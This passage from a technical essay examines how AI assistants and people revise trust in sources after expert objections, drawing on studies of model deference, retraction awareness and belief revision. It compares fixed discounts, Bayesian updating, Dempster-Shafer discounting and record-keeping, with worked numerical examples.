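A detailed track record allows a better check on how much models adjust their trust. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received a 20-week log of two villagers' forecasts of whether a river would rise or fall. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models gave new forecasts more credence when they came from the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15.5 points (Llama) to 41.1 points (Qwen).

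If the models began with no view about the river, the gap should have been about 36 points. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the better forecaster has an expected accuracy of 19/22, or 86%, and the other has 11/22, or 50%. Qwen's gap was close to that, while Llama's was less than half as large.

Five of the six models also gave more credence to the better forecaster's claims about natural causes, such as the cause of a recurring fever in the village, but hardly any more to claims about spirits. Limiting trust by subject makes sense, although skill at predicting river levels is also only weak evidence that someone understands what causes fevers.

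Some recent models can do the calculation almost perfectly when the prompt contains every number needed, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did with the linked reports in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. For such models, the main difficulty is probably estimating reliability well. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports synthetic tests of a memory system that updates by Bayes' rule. With accurate reliability estimates, it scored 100, compared with 74.3 for a system that kept the latest claim. With the same reliability assigned to every claim, it scored 67.1, compared with 73.5 for keeping the latest claim. So Bayes' rule won't help an assistant much if the assistant assumes that every challenger has the toxicologist's rates.

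### When an expert simply disagrees

Models can defer to experts even when the experts give no reasons. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 how up to nine others had answered yes-or-no questions, then asked the models the same questions. When all nine were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer to 37% of reading-comprehension questions if the nine were experts, but 16% if they were other language models. In another test, where one human expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models moved towards the expert in 81–95% of the cases where they changed their answers, depending on the type of question. An assistant built on one of these models might therefore believe a toxicologist over an AI challenger with a better record.

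Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how much this deference can reduce accuracy. They gave models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. After each answer, they told the model that another assistant, specialised in the field, disagreed. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points in the five models they tested on the full set of 1,989 questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

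Changing answers is risky for a model that is usually right. If it has 90 correct answers out of 100 and reverses 5% of them, it loses 4.5 correct answers. To make up for this, it has to reverse 45% of its ten wrong answers. In general, changing answers improves accuracy only if

(share of wrong answers reversed) / (share of correct answers reversed) > a / (1 − a)

where a is the accuracy before any changes. At 90%, the model must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one. Llama and Mistral were four to six times as likely, which was about 20% short of what they needed. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were less than three times as likely. On a smaller set of 250 questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash also fell short. Only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the threshold, and it was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall.

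The models also changed correct answers when an anonymous source disagreed, so the expert label explains only part of these errors. When both sources gave identical arguments, the label raised the share of reversed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 2.0 points for the four newer models combined.

The expert in this experiment disagreed with every answer, right or wrong, so its objections carried no information. The models couldn't have known this, and a real specialist's disagreement would have deserved some weight, so the loss of accuracy doesn't prove they were irrational. But they could have rechecked the excerpt. If the toxicologist disputes something the assistant can look up, the assistant should look it up before changing its answer.

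### Conclusions drawn from a discredited source

After the assistant lowers its trust in the health site, it also needs to reconsider the conclusions it drew from the site. It might wrongly keep an answer that has lost its only support, or drop one that other evidence still supports.

Dropping supported answers was the more common mistake in most of Park and colleagues' tests. In the simple task described earlier, the ten small open-weight models they tested often dropped a candidate who had lost priority but still had the highest score. The models were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in three sizes each, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two OLMo models.

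The researchers ran the same test on three sets of reasoning problems. In the last two columns, the first figure is for immediate answers and the second is for answers after brief reasoning.

| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% → 74.5% | 93.1% → 91.8% |
| bAbI (tracking changing situations) | 76.1% | 64.5% → 79.8% | 56.4% → 80.1% |
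| FOLIO (logic) | 63.1% | 30.9% → 53.5% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 52.7% | 28.6% → 41.2% | 42.3% → 58.4% |

The models scored low on the logic problems partly because they found them hard to begin with. But their accuracy on FOLIO still halved when they answered immediately and the answer should have stayed the same. bAbI was the only dataset where the models did worse when the answer should have changed.

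The models' written reasoning shows one way the mistake happens. After a candidate lost priority, some responses excluded that candidate and compared only the other two. After an objection to the health site, an assistant could similarly reject everything the site said, including claims that a regulator also makes.

Instructing the five tested models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average when the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Fine-tuning on similar cases helped much more, but the benefit carried over only modestly to other kinds of problem.

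People make both kinds of mistake. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

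David Lagnado and Nigel Harvey (2008) studied discredited evidence in criminal cases and found that people could also doubt too much of the remaining evidence. Participants who learned that one piece of incriminating evidence was unsound sometimes gave less weight to other incriminating evidence as well. That is reasonable if both pieces might be wrong for the same reason, such as a dishonest officer having supplied them, but not if they are unrelated.

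The small models that dropped supported answers made a mistake more like the one Lagnado and Harvey describe. Continued influence is a greater danger when an agent stores a conclusion without its reasons, as in the simulations where agents relied on old security checks after a signing key became invalid. *PACMI* (2026) points out that existing tests of agent memory don't measure whether a system can find later memories affected by outdated evidence. It proposes a version of a truth maintenance system, an older kind of AI program that records which premises support each conclusion and withdraws any conclusion that loses its support. In an agent's memory, the records are ordinary sentences, so a language model has to work out which ones the new evidence affects.

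An assistant could therefore make both mistakes with the same site. It might abandon a well-supported answer about one additive during the conversation with the toxicologist, then a week later repeat from memory an unsupported answer about another additive.

### Do models know which papers journals have retracted?

When a journal retracts a paper, the objection is public and comes from the publisher, so an assistant should find it easier to apply than the toxicologist's objection.

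But the retraction may be missing from models' training data. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a large public collection of scientific papers, and found about 12,200, roughly a third of those searched for. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Not all of these papers have false results, since journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism or duplicate publication.

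Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models had no internet access. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when they were right, their explanations were often wrong. Many of their incorrect answers said only that the text didn't mention a retraction.

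The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When Thelwall gave them the titles and abstracts of unretracted papers, only 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers reported a retraction. Across the three models, the hit rate was about 15% and the false-alarm rate was about 0.06%. If these rates held generally, a model's failure to mention a retraction would be almost no evidence that a paper was sound.

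The chance that a reported retraction is real depends on how likely a retraction was to begin with. If journals have retracted 1 in 1,000 papers of a given kind, only about 21% of the retractions that the models report will be real. If the assistant already had reason to put the chance at 20%, the report raises it to about 98%. The true hit rate for ordinary papers is probably below 15%, since these were famous cases. Whether the starting chance is low or high, searching for the retraction notice is better than relying on the model's memory.

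Asking these models to judge the papers directly wouldn't solve the problem. When Thelwall used Gemma 3 27B to look for clear errors in the methods of published articles, it flagged at least 95% of the articles in every journal tested. In a check of 30 articles, only two had claimed errors that were plausible and serious. As a challenger, Gemma would object to almost everything, so its objections would give almost no information about which papers to trust less.

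Models may do much better if the prompt identifies the correction. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each version had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and the test used laws instead of scientific papers, but the result suggests that a search tool could help a great deal by attaching retraction notices to the papers it returns.

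Crossref, an organisation that registers scientific publications, already provides retraction data that such a tool could use. The data wouldn't include one toxicologist's objection to a health website, so the assistant would have to store that objection and retrieve it whenever it used the site.

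## When is a fixed discount good enough?

A developer can use ordinary code, rather than a language model, to decide how far an objection should lower trust. Code may do this better, since some models rate sources sensibly and then barely use the ratings. The simplest option is a *fixed discount*, which lowers trust by the same amount after any expert objection. It needs no record of the challenger, so it works from the first day, when no such record exists.

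### Three fixed rules

A developer could choose any of these:

- The multiplication rule multiplies trust by a constant, such as 0.7.
- The log-odds rule subtracts a constant from the log-odds. Subtracting 1.10, for example, divides the odds by 3.
- The waiting rule ignores an objection until a second one arrives.

The table compares them for one objection from the toxicologist.

| Starting trust | Bayes' rule | Log-odds rule | Multiplication rule | Waiting rule |
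|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The log-odds rule matches Bayes' rule exactly, because −1.10 is the natural logarithm of the toxicologist's likelihood ratio of 1/3. It stays exact for any group of challengers whose objections all have the same likelihood ratio, even if some object more often than others.

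The multiplication rule looks just as good at a starting trust of 0.80 only by coincidence. It treats an objection as nearly 10-to-1 evidence against a site that starts at 0.95, but as only 1.6-to-1 evidence against one that starts at 0.30. It therefore counts an objection most heavily against the sources that the assistant has most reason to trust. At 0.95, its error adds 0.039 to the expected Brier score.

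The waiting rule makes some sense for a famous site that hundreds of experts have read, because at least one of them will object even if the site is reliable. For an obscure site, the rule may lead the assistant to ignore the only warning it will get. Leaving trust at 0.80 when it should be 0.57 adds 0.052 to the expected Brier score. The rule also gives little protection against a dishonest challenger, who can get around it by opening a second account.

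### What it costs to treat all challengers alike

Some real challengers are more informative than others. Suppose half are careful, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and half are careless, with a rate of 50%. Both kinds have a hit rate of 60%. Each kind examines 100 sites like the health site, of which 80 are reliable.

| Challengers | Reliable sites flagged | Unreliable sites flagged | Correct trust after an objection |
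|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 12 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Careless | 40 | 12 | 40/52 = 0.77 |
| Both together | 44 | 24 | 44/68 = 0.65 |

An assistant that can't tell the two kinds of challenger apart should lower trust to 0.65 after any objection. That is much closer to 0.77 than to 0.25 because careless challengers account for 52 of the 68 objections.

Since an error in trust adds its square to the expected Brier score, stating 0.65 costs about 0.158 for each objection from a careful challenger and 0.015 for each one from a careless challenger. The average over all 68 objections is

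(16 × 0.158 + 52 × 0.015) / 68 ≈ 0.049

The average is the best single value because it minimizes the average squared distance to the numbers being averaged. After an objection, the expected Brier score is 0.228 with this single value and 0.180 with the two correct values.

A *calibrated update* tries to use the correct value for each challenger, but it has to estimate that value. Let p be the correct value, e the error in the estimate, and y the outcome (1 if the site is reliable and 0 if it isn't). The squared difference between the stated trust and the outcome is then

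(p + e − y)² = (p − y)² + 2e(p − y) + e²

The correct update would have scored (p − y)². The middle term, 2e(p − y), averages to zero if the errors are unrelated to whether the site is reliable, because y equals p on average. That leaves the average of e² as the penalty for estimation error. The calibrated update therefore beats the single value if the average of e² is below 0.049, or a root-mean-square error below about 0.22.

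An assistant could guess which kind of challenger it was dealing with and use 0.25 or 0.77 accordingly. It could guess wrong for up to 18% of objections before the single value did better. If it checks the challenger's verdicts on three sites that turned out to be reliable, and calls the challenger careful only if the challenger objected to none of them, it will guess wrong for about 13% of objections.

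A fixed discount is the better choice when challengers are similar. If their false-alarm rates are 15% and 25% instead of 5% and 50%, the correct values are 0.50 and 0.63, and using a single value for both adds only 0.004 to the loss. A calibrated update does better only if its error stays below about 0.06. To estimate a false-alarm rate that precisely, the assistant would need the challenger's verdicts on about 60 reliable sites, even if it already knew the hit rate, and few challengers will ever have such a record.

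The advantage of calibration also depends on the direction of the assistant's errors. Its trust might always be too high for unreliable sites and too low for reliable ones. This could happen if polished but false pages lead it to believe that their critics are careless. In the example with false-alarm rates of 5% and 50%, errors of just over 0.06 in that direction cancel the whole advantage.

### Why simple rules often do well

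Crude formulas have a long record of matching sophisticated ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining the same information to make a prediction, including expert judgment, a statistical formula with weights fitted to past cases, and a formula that gave every variable the same weight. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes.

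| Prediction | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades in Illinois | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings in Oregon | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only for the patients, where there were 78 cases per variable. With few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance. Dawes suggests that they need 15 to 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights. By that rough standard, a system that fitted a separate weight to each of 50 challengers would need 750 to 1,000 sites whose quality had become clear.

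Equal weights also lose little accuracy because predictions change slowly as the weights move away from the best ones. For instance, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

Dawes's results partly support the log-odds rule, which gives every objection the same weight. But they are correlations, which measure only whether a method puts cases in roughly the right order. A correlation would stay high even if the method set every site's trust 0.3 too low. Dawes also assumed that people knew whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. That assumption fails when the objection comes from a competitor who mostly attacks reliable rivals.

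In another of Dawes's examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the doctors' codes did. Dawes concludes that experts are better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. An assistant could likewise use the language model to identify the challenger, the grounds for the objection and any conflict of interest, and use code to do the arithmetic.

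A fixed rule is also easier to audit. If the owner of the health site asks why trust fell from 0.80 to 0.57, a developer can show the whole calculation in one line. Anyone can repeat it, and two assistants with the same rule will get the same result.

A fixed discount prevents one kind of manipulation but makes others easier. An attacker can't build up a good record on easy cases and then exploit it in a valuable one. That can happen when an objection's weight depends on the expert's record, even if the penalties for false reports escalate. But under a fixed discount, an objection from any new identity lowers trust in the source by the full standard amount, and an attacker can work out in advance exactly how much damage each objection will do.

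### Discounting in Dempster-Shafer theory

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have long used a discounting method from *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which, unlike ordinary probability, lets a reasoner leave some belief uncommitted. The reasoner divides a total belief of 1 among sets of possibilities, and the share it assigns to the set of all possibilities represents ignorance.

*Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework using contextual discounting* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) describes a sensor that assigns 0.5 to an aircraft being an airplane and 0.5 to its being a rocket. The user thinks the sensor may be unreliable and applies a discount rate of 0.4. Each 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 goes to "airplane, helicopter or rocket", which covers every possibility and favors none. Glenn Shafer introduced this rule on intuitive grounds.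 Philippe Smets later derived it from the assumption that a reliable sensor should be fully accepted and an unreliable one gives no information.

The same method applies to the health site's claim that an additive damages the liver. With trust of 0.80, the assistant assigns 0.80 to "harmful" and leaves 0.20 uncommitted. After the toxicologist's objection, the figures are 0.57 and 0.43. Discounting distinguishes undercutting a claim from rebutting it, because none of the weight taken from "harmful" goes to "harmless". If the assistant has to act, it can split the uncommitted part evenly, which gives a probability of 0.79 that the additive is harmful, the same figure as in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

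Dempster-Shafer theory doesn't determine how large the discount should be. The discount rate is one minus trust, so the assistant still has to work out how far the objection lowers trust. Applying a standard rate of 0.3 after every objection would be the same as using the multiplication rule.

Mercier and colleagues let the discount depend on what is true, which suits a site that raises false alarms but never misses a real danger. They learn discount rates from cases with known answers by choosing the rates that minimise squared error. In their small illustration with two sensors, the best rates changed when the sensors were combined instead of used separately. A discount that suits a source alone may therefore be wrong for an assistant that also consults other sources.

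Guan and Bell (1993) prove in *Discounting and Combination Operations in Evidential Reasoning* that the order of the steps also matters. Suppose two sites both report that the additive is harmful, and trust in each has fallen to 0.57. If the assistant discounts each report before combining them, it assigns 0.82 to "harmful". If it combines them first and then discounts the result, it assigns 0.57. Discounting first is right if the sites would fail independently, while combining first is right if they share an owner and would fail together.

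### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate, and gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people gave advice a weight of 39%. Averaging two equally good, independent estimates would give the advice a weight of 50%, so people seem to favour their own opinions. The true figure may be lower, because the data showed signs of publication bias and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero.

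Descriptions of the adviser changed how much weight people gave the advice, but not by much. The weight was 32% when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The difference between poor and neutral was not statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual accuracy of the advice did not predict how much weight people gave it.

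This is close to a fixed discount. Suppose a person starts with trust of 0.80 in the health site, and an adviser puts it at 0.20. With these weights, trust would fall to 0.61 if the adviser seemed poor and to 0.51 if the adviser seemed good. In the earlier example, the correct values were 0.77 for the careless challenger and 0.25 for the careful one. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of the experiments used quantities such as prices and distances, not trust in a source.

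Averages also hide what individuals do. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but people often kept their first estimate unchanged, and in some studies this was more common than compromise. They rarely adopted the advice completely. An average weight of 39% can therefore include people who ignore the advice.

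People also make too little use of additional advice. In Yaniv (2012), participants gave roughly the same total weight to other people's opinions whether there were two, four or eight of them. That would be sensible if the opinions were copies of one another, but it wastes a lot of information if they are independent.

Giving advice too little weight may be a reasonable habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that outside the experiments too much trust can be very harmful. In the same project's simulations, described in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, agents get no feedback and can't tell their advisers apart. A fixed discount is easiest to defend under those conditions, which an assistant can avoid by keeping records.

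### How fixed rules go wrong over time

A rule that works for one objection may fail badly when a program applies it repeatedly. Suppose four people copy the toxicologist's objection, and the program treats all five messages as separate objections. The multiplication rule lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.13, and the log-odds rule lowers it to 0.02, but the correct figure is still 0.57. If a site starts at 0.95, the multiplication rule lowers trust below one half after just two copies of the same message.

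If the five objections are independent, the multiplication rule is wrong in the opposite direction, leaving trust at 0.13 when it should be 0.02. Counting each origin once would fix the problem with copies, but the experiment with linked reports showed that this loses information when the reports are only partly dependent.

Even independent objections will wear down a good source if the program never counts the reviewers who found nothing wrong. Haenni and Hartmann give a formula for any number of independent reports from equally informative sources. With the toxicologist's rates, n objections and m examinations without an objection give

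new odds = old odds × (1/3)ⁿ × 2ᵐ

Suppose ten such experts review the site and two object, which is the expected number for a reliable site. The formula raises trust in the site from 0.80 to 0.99, but a program that counts only the two objections lowers it to 0.31 with the log-odds rule or 0.39 with the multiplication rule.

Adding 0.69 to the log-odds for each examination without an objection repairs the log-odds rule. The multiplication rule is harder to repair. For example, dividing by 0.7 to reverse an objection would raise trust of 0.80 to 1.14, which isn't a probability.

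### Starting with a default and learning from the record

The assistant can begin with the same default shift in log-odds for every challenger, then adjust it towards what each challenger's own record supports as outcomes accumulate.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) offers some support for using a fixed discount. It proves that certain simple rules, including one that just counts the points for and against, are equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. Weakening the prior gives a range of methods from the simple rule to ordinary regression, and those in between performed better than either. In these terms, using a fixed discount means having an infinitely strong prior that all challengers are alike.

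In the example of careful and careless challengers, the average false-alarm rate is 27.5% and the hit rate is 60%. The assistant could treat each of these defaults as though it came from ten past cases:

false-alarm rate = (2.75 + reliable sites flagged) / (10 + reliable sites examined)

hit rate = (6 + unreliable sites flagged) / (10 + unreliable sites examined)

The likelihood ratio of the next objection is the first estimate divided by the second. For a site that starts at 0.80, the table shows the trust that would remain after an objection if the challenger's record happens to match its true rates.

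| Challenger's record | Careful challenger | Careless challenger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20 reliable and 5 unreliable sites | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 100 reliable and 25 unreliable sites | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Correct trust | 0.25 | 0.77 |

With the 25-site record, imperfect estimates lead to a loss of about 0.01 per objection, compared with 0.049 for the fixed discount. Real records will give better or worse estimates than this one by chance, so the average loss would be somewhat higher.

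Treating the default as worth ten cases was arbitrary. How much it should be worth depends on how widely challengers differ. If m is the average false-alarm rate and v is its variance between challengers, a Beta distribution with that average and variance is worth

m(1 − m)/v − 1

cases. That is about 3 if the rates are 5% and 50%, and 63 if they are 15% and 25%. The assistant should therefore abandon the default quickly when challengers vary a lot, and slowly when they are nearly alike.

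### Language models that learn from a record

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn whom to trust from a record of past answers. Each model saw how four peer models had answered five earlier questions, then saw their answers to a new question before answering it. The record did not include the correct answers, so the model had to judge which peers had been right.

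The researchers split the task into two stages because small models that received everything at once mostly ignored the record, even after training. In the first stage, the model received only the record and wrote a profile of each peer. In the second, it received the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record.

In the harder version of the test, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers. The researchers also reversed this for the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when the peers gave answers without explanations.

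| Model | No record | With profiles, trusted peer right | With profiles, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B, after training | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Gemini clearly used the profiles, since it gained 12 points when the trusted peer was right and scored 38 points below its no-record result when that peer was wrong. GPT-5-mini gained and lost little, apparently because it relied more on its own judgment.

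Gemini may still have been reasonable to trust the peer, even where its accuracy falls in the last column. If its accuracy without a record would have been 84.4% whether or not the peer failed, using the profiles helps as long as the trusted peer fails on fewer than about a quarter of new questions. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, five correct answers out of five suggest a failure rate of 14%. But trusting a short record so completely leaves the model exposed if the peer changes or an attacker takes it over, a risk Zhou and colleagues warn about.

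Giving the model its own independent answer alongside the peers' answers was a partial remedy. On 40 science questions where all four peers were wrong and explained their reasoning, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 52.5% to 67.5% and GPT-5-mini's from 67.5% to 80%. Each question accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

The peers' records were also much clearer than a toxicologist's would be, because each peer in the harder test was either always right or always wrong. For an assistant, the most useful idea is probably separating the two stages. Code could calculate a challenger's hit and false-alarm rates before the model reads a persuasive new objection.

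### Limiting the effect of one challenger

A cap on the discount protects the assistant when a challenger's good record no longer predicts whether their objections are right. For example, the assistant could let one challenger divide its odds on any source by at most 6, unless it has checked the grounds for the objection. That challenger's word alone could then lower trust from 0.80 to no less than 0.40, or from 0.95 to no less than 0.76.

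The cap should cover everything a challenger sends about a source, or the challenger could get around it by splitting one objection into several messages. It should also cover copies of the objection and other objections from the same audit.

A cap discards some good information. The careful challenger's objection should have lowered trust to 0.25, so stopping at 0.40 adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score for each of that challenger's objections. Resnick and Sami proved that some loss is unavoidable. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, a system that is safe against n false raters has to discard about log n information from each honest rater in the worst case, so protecting against 100 false raters discards only about twice as much as protecting against 10.

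### Keeping and scoring the log

A record is only useful if the assistant writes it before the outcome is known. Dawes recommends that clinicians keep such records of their own predictions, so that hindsight can't alter them and failures are as easy to recall as successes. For each objection, the assistant should store:

- the source, its subject and its owner at the time
- the challenger, and whoever first made the objection
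- the stated grounds, and any gain the challenger stands to make
- trust before and after, with the rates that produced the change
- what would later count as showing that the source was reliable or unreliable

The log also needs the sites that the challenger examined without objecting, since both rates depend on them.

Once the outcome is known, the assistant can score the objection by how much it reduced the squared error. If the health site proves unreliable, lowering trust from 0.80 to 0.57 reduces the squared error by 0.31. If the site proves reliable, the same change increases it by 0.14. The toxicologist's 28 objections reduced the squared error by 0.05 on average, so they count as useful even though only 12 were correct.

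The developer should run the fixed discount on the same log and compare its score with the calibrated update's. In the example with false-alarm rates of 5% and 50%, a perfectly calibrated update would need about 70 resolved objections to show an advantage of two standard errors. With rates of 15% and 25%, it would need about 1,000. If the calibrated update shows no advantage after several hundred resolved objections, the fixed discount is probably good enough.

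Acting on an objection can also distort the outcomes. Dawes describes a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets small tips. Similarly, if the assistant stops using every flagged site, it may never find out which of them were reliable. It should keep checking a random sample of them, even if it no longer shows their answers to users.

### Objections that never resolve

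Many objections will never have a clear outcome. Leaving them out is better than counting them as failures, which would punish honest critics of sources that are hard to check, or as successes, which would reward vague accusations. But leaving them out can still mislead, because scandals tend to come to light while nobody reports that an ordinary website is fine.

Suppose the assistant learns the outcomes for 9 of the 12 unreliable sites the toxicologist flagged, but for only 4 of the 16 reliable ones. The toxicologist then seems to have been right in 9 of 13 cases, or 69%, when the real figure is 12 of 28, or 43%. To correct this, the assistant could investigate a random 5 of the 15 unresolved cases and count each result three times. On average, the sample would contain one unreliable site and four reliable ones, which would bring the totals back to 12 and 16.

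If a full investigation isn't possible, the assistant can give the challenger partial credit. For example, if spot checks and other reviewers suggest a 70% chance that a flagged site is unreliable, the objection can count as 0.7 of a hit and 0.3 of a false alarm. The 70% estimate must leave out the objection itself, or challengers would earn credit from their own accusations.

If nothing more happens, the assistant's trust in a site shouldn't return to 0.80 just because time has passed. But if regulators are inspecting such sites and would expose half of the unreliable ones within a year, a year without the site being exposed doubles the odds that it is reliable. Trust would recover from 0.57 to 0.73. If nobody is inspecting, trust should stay at 0.57.
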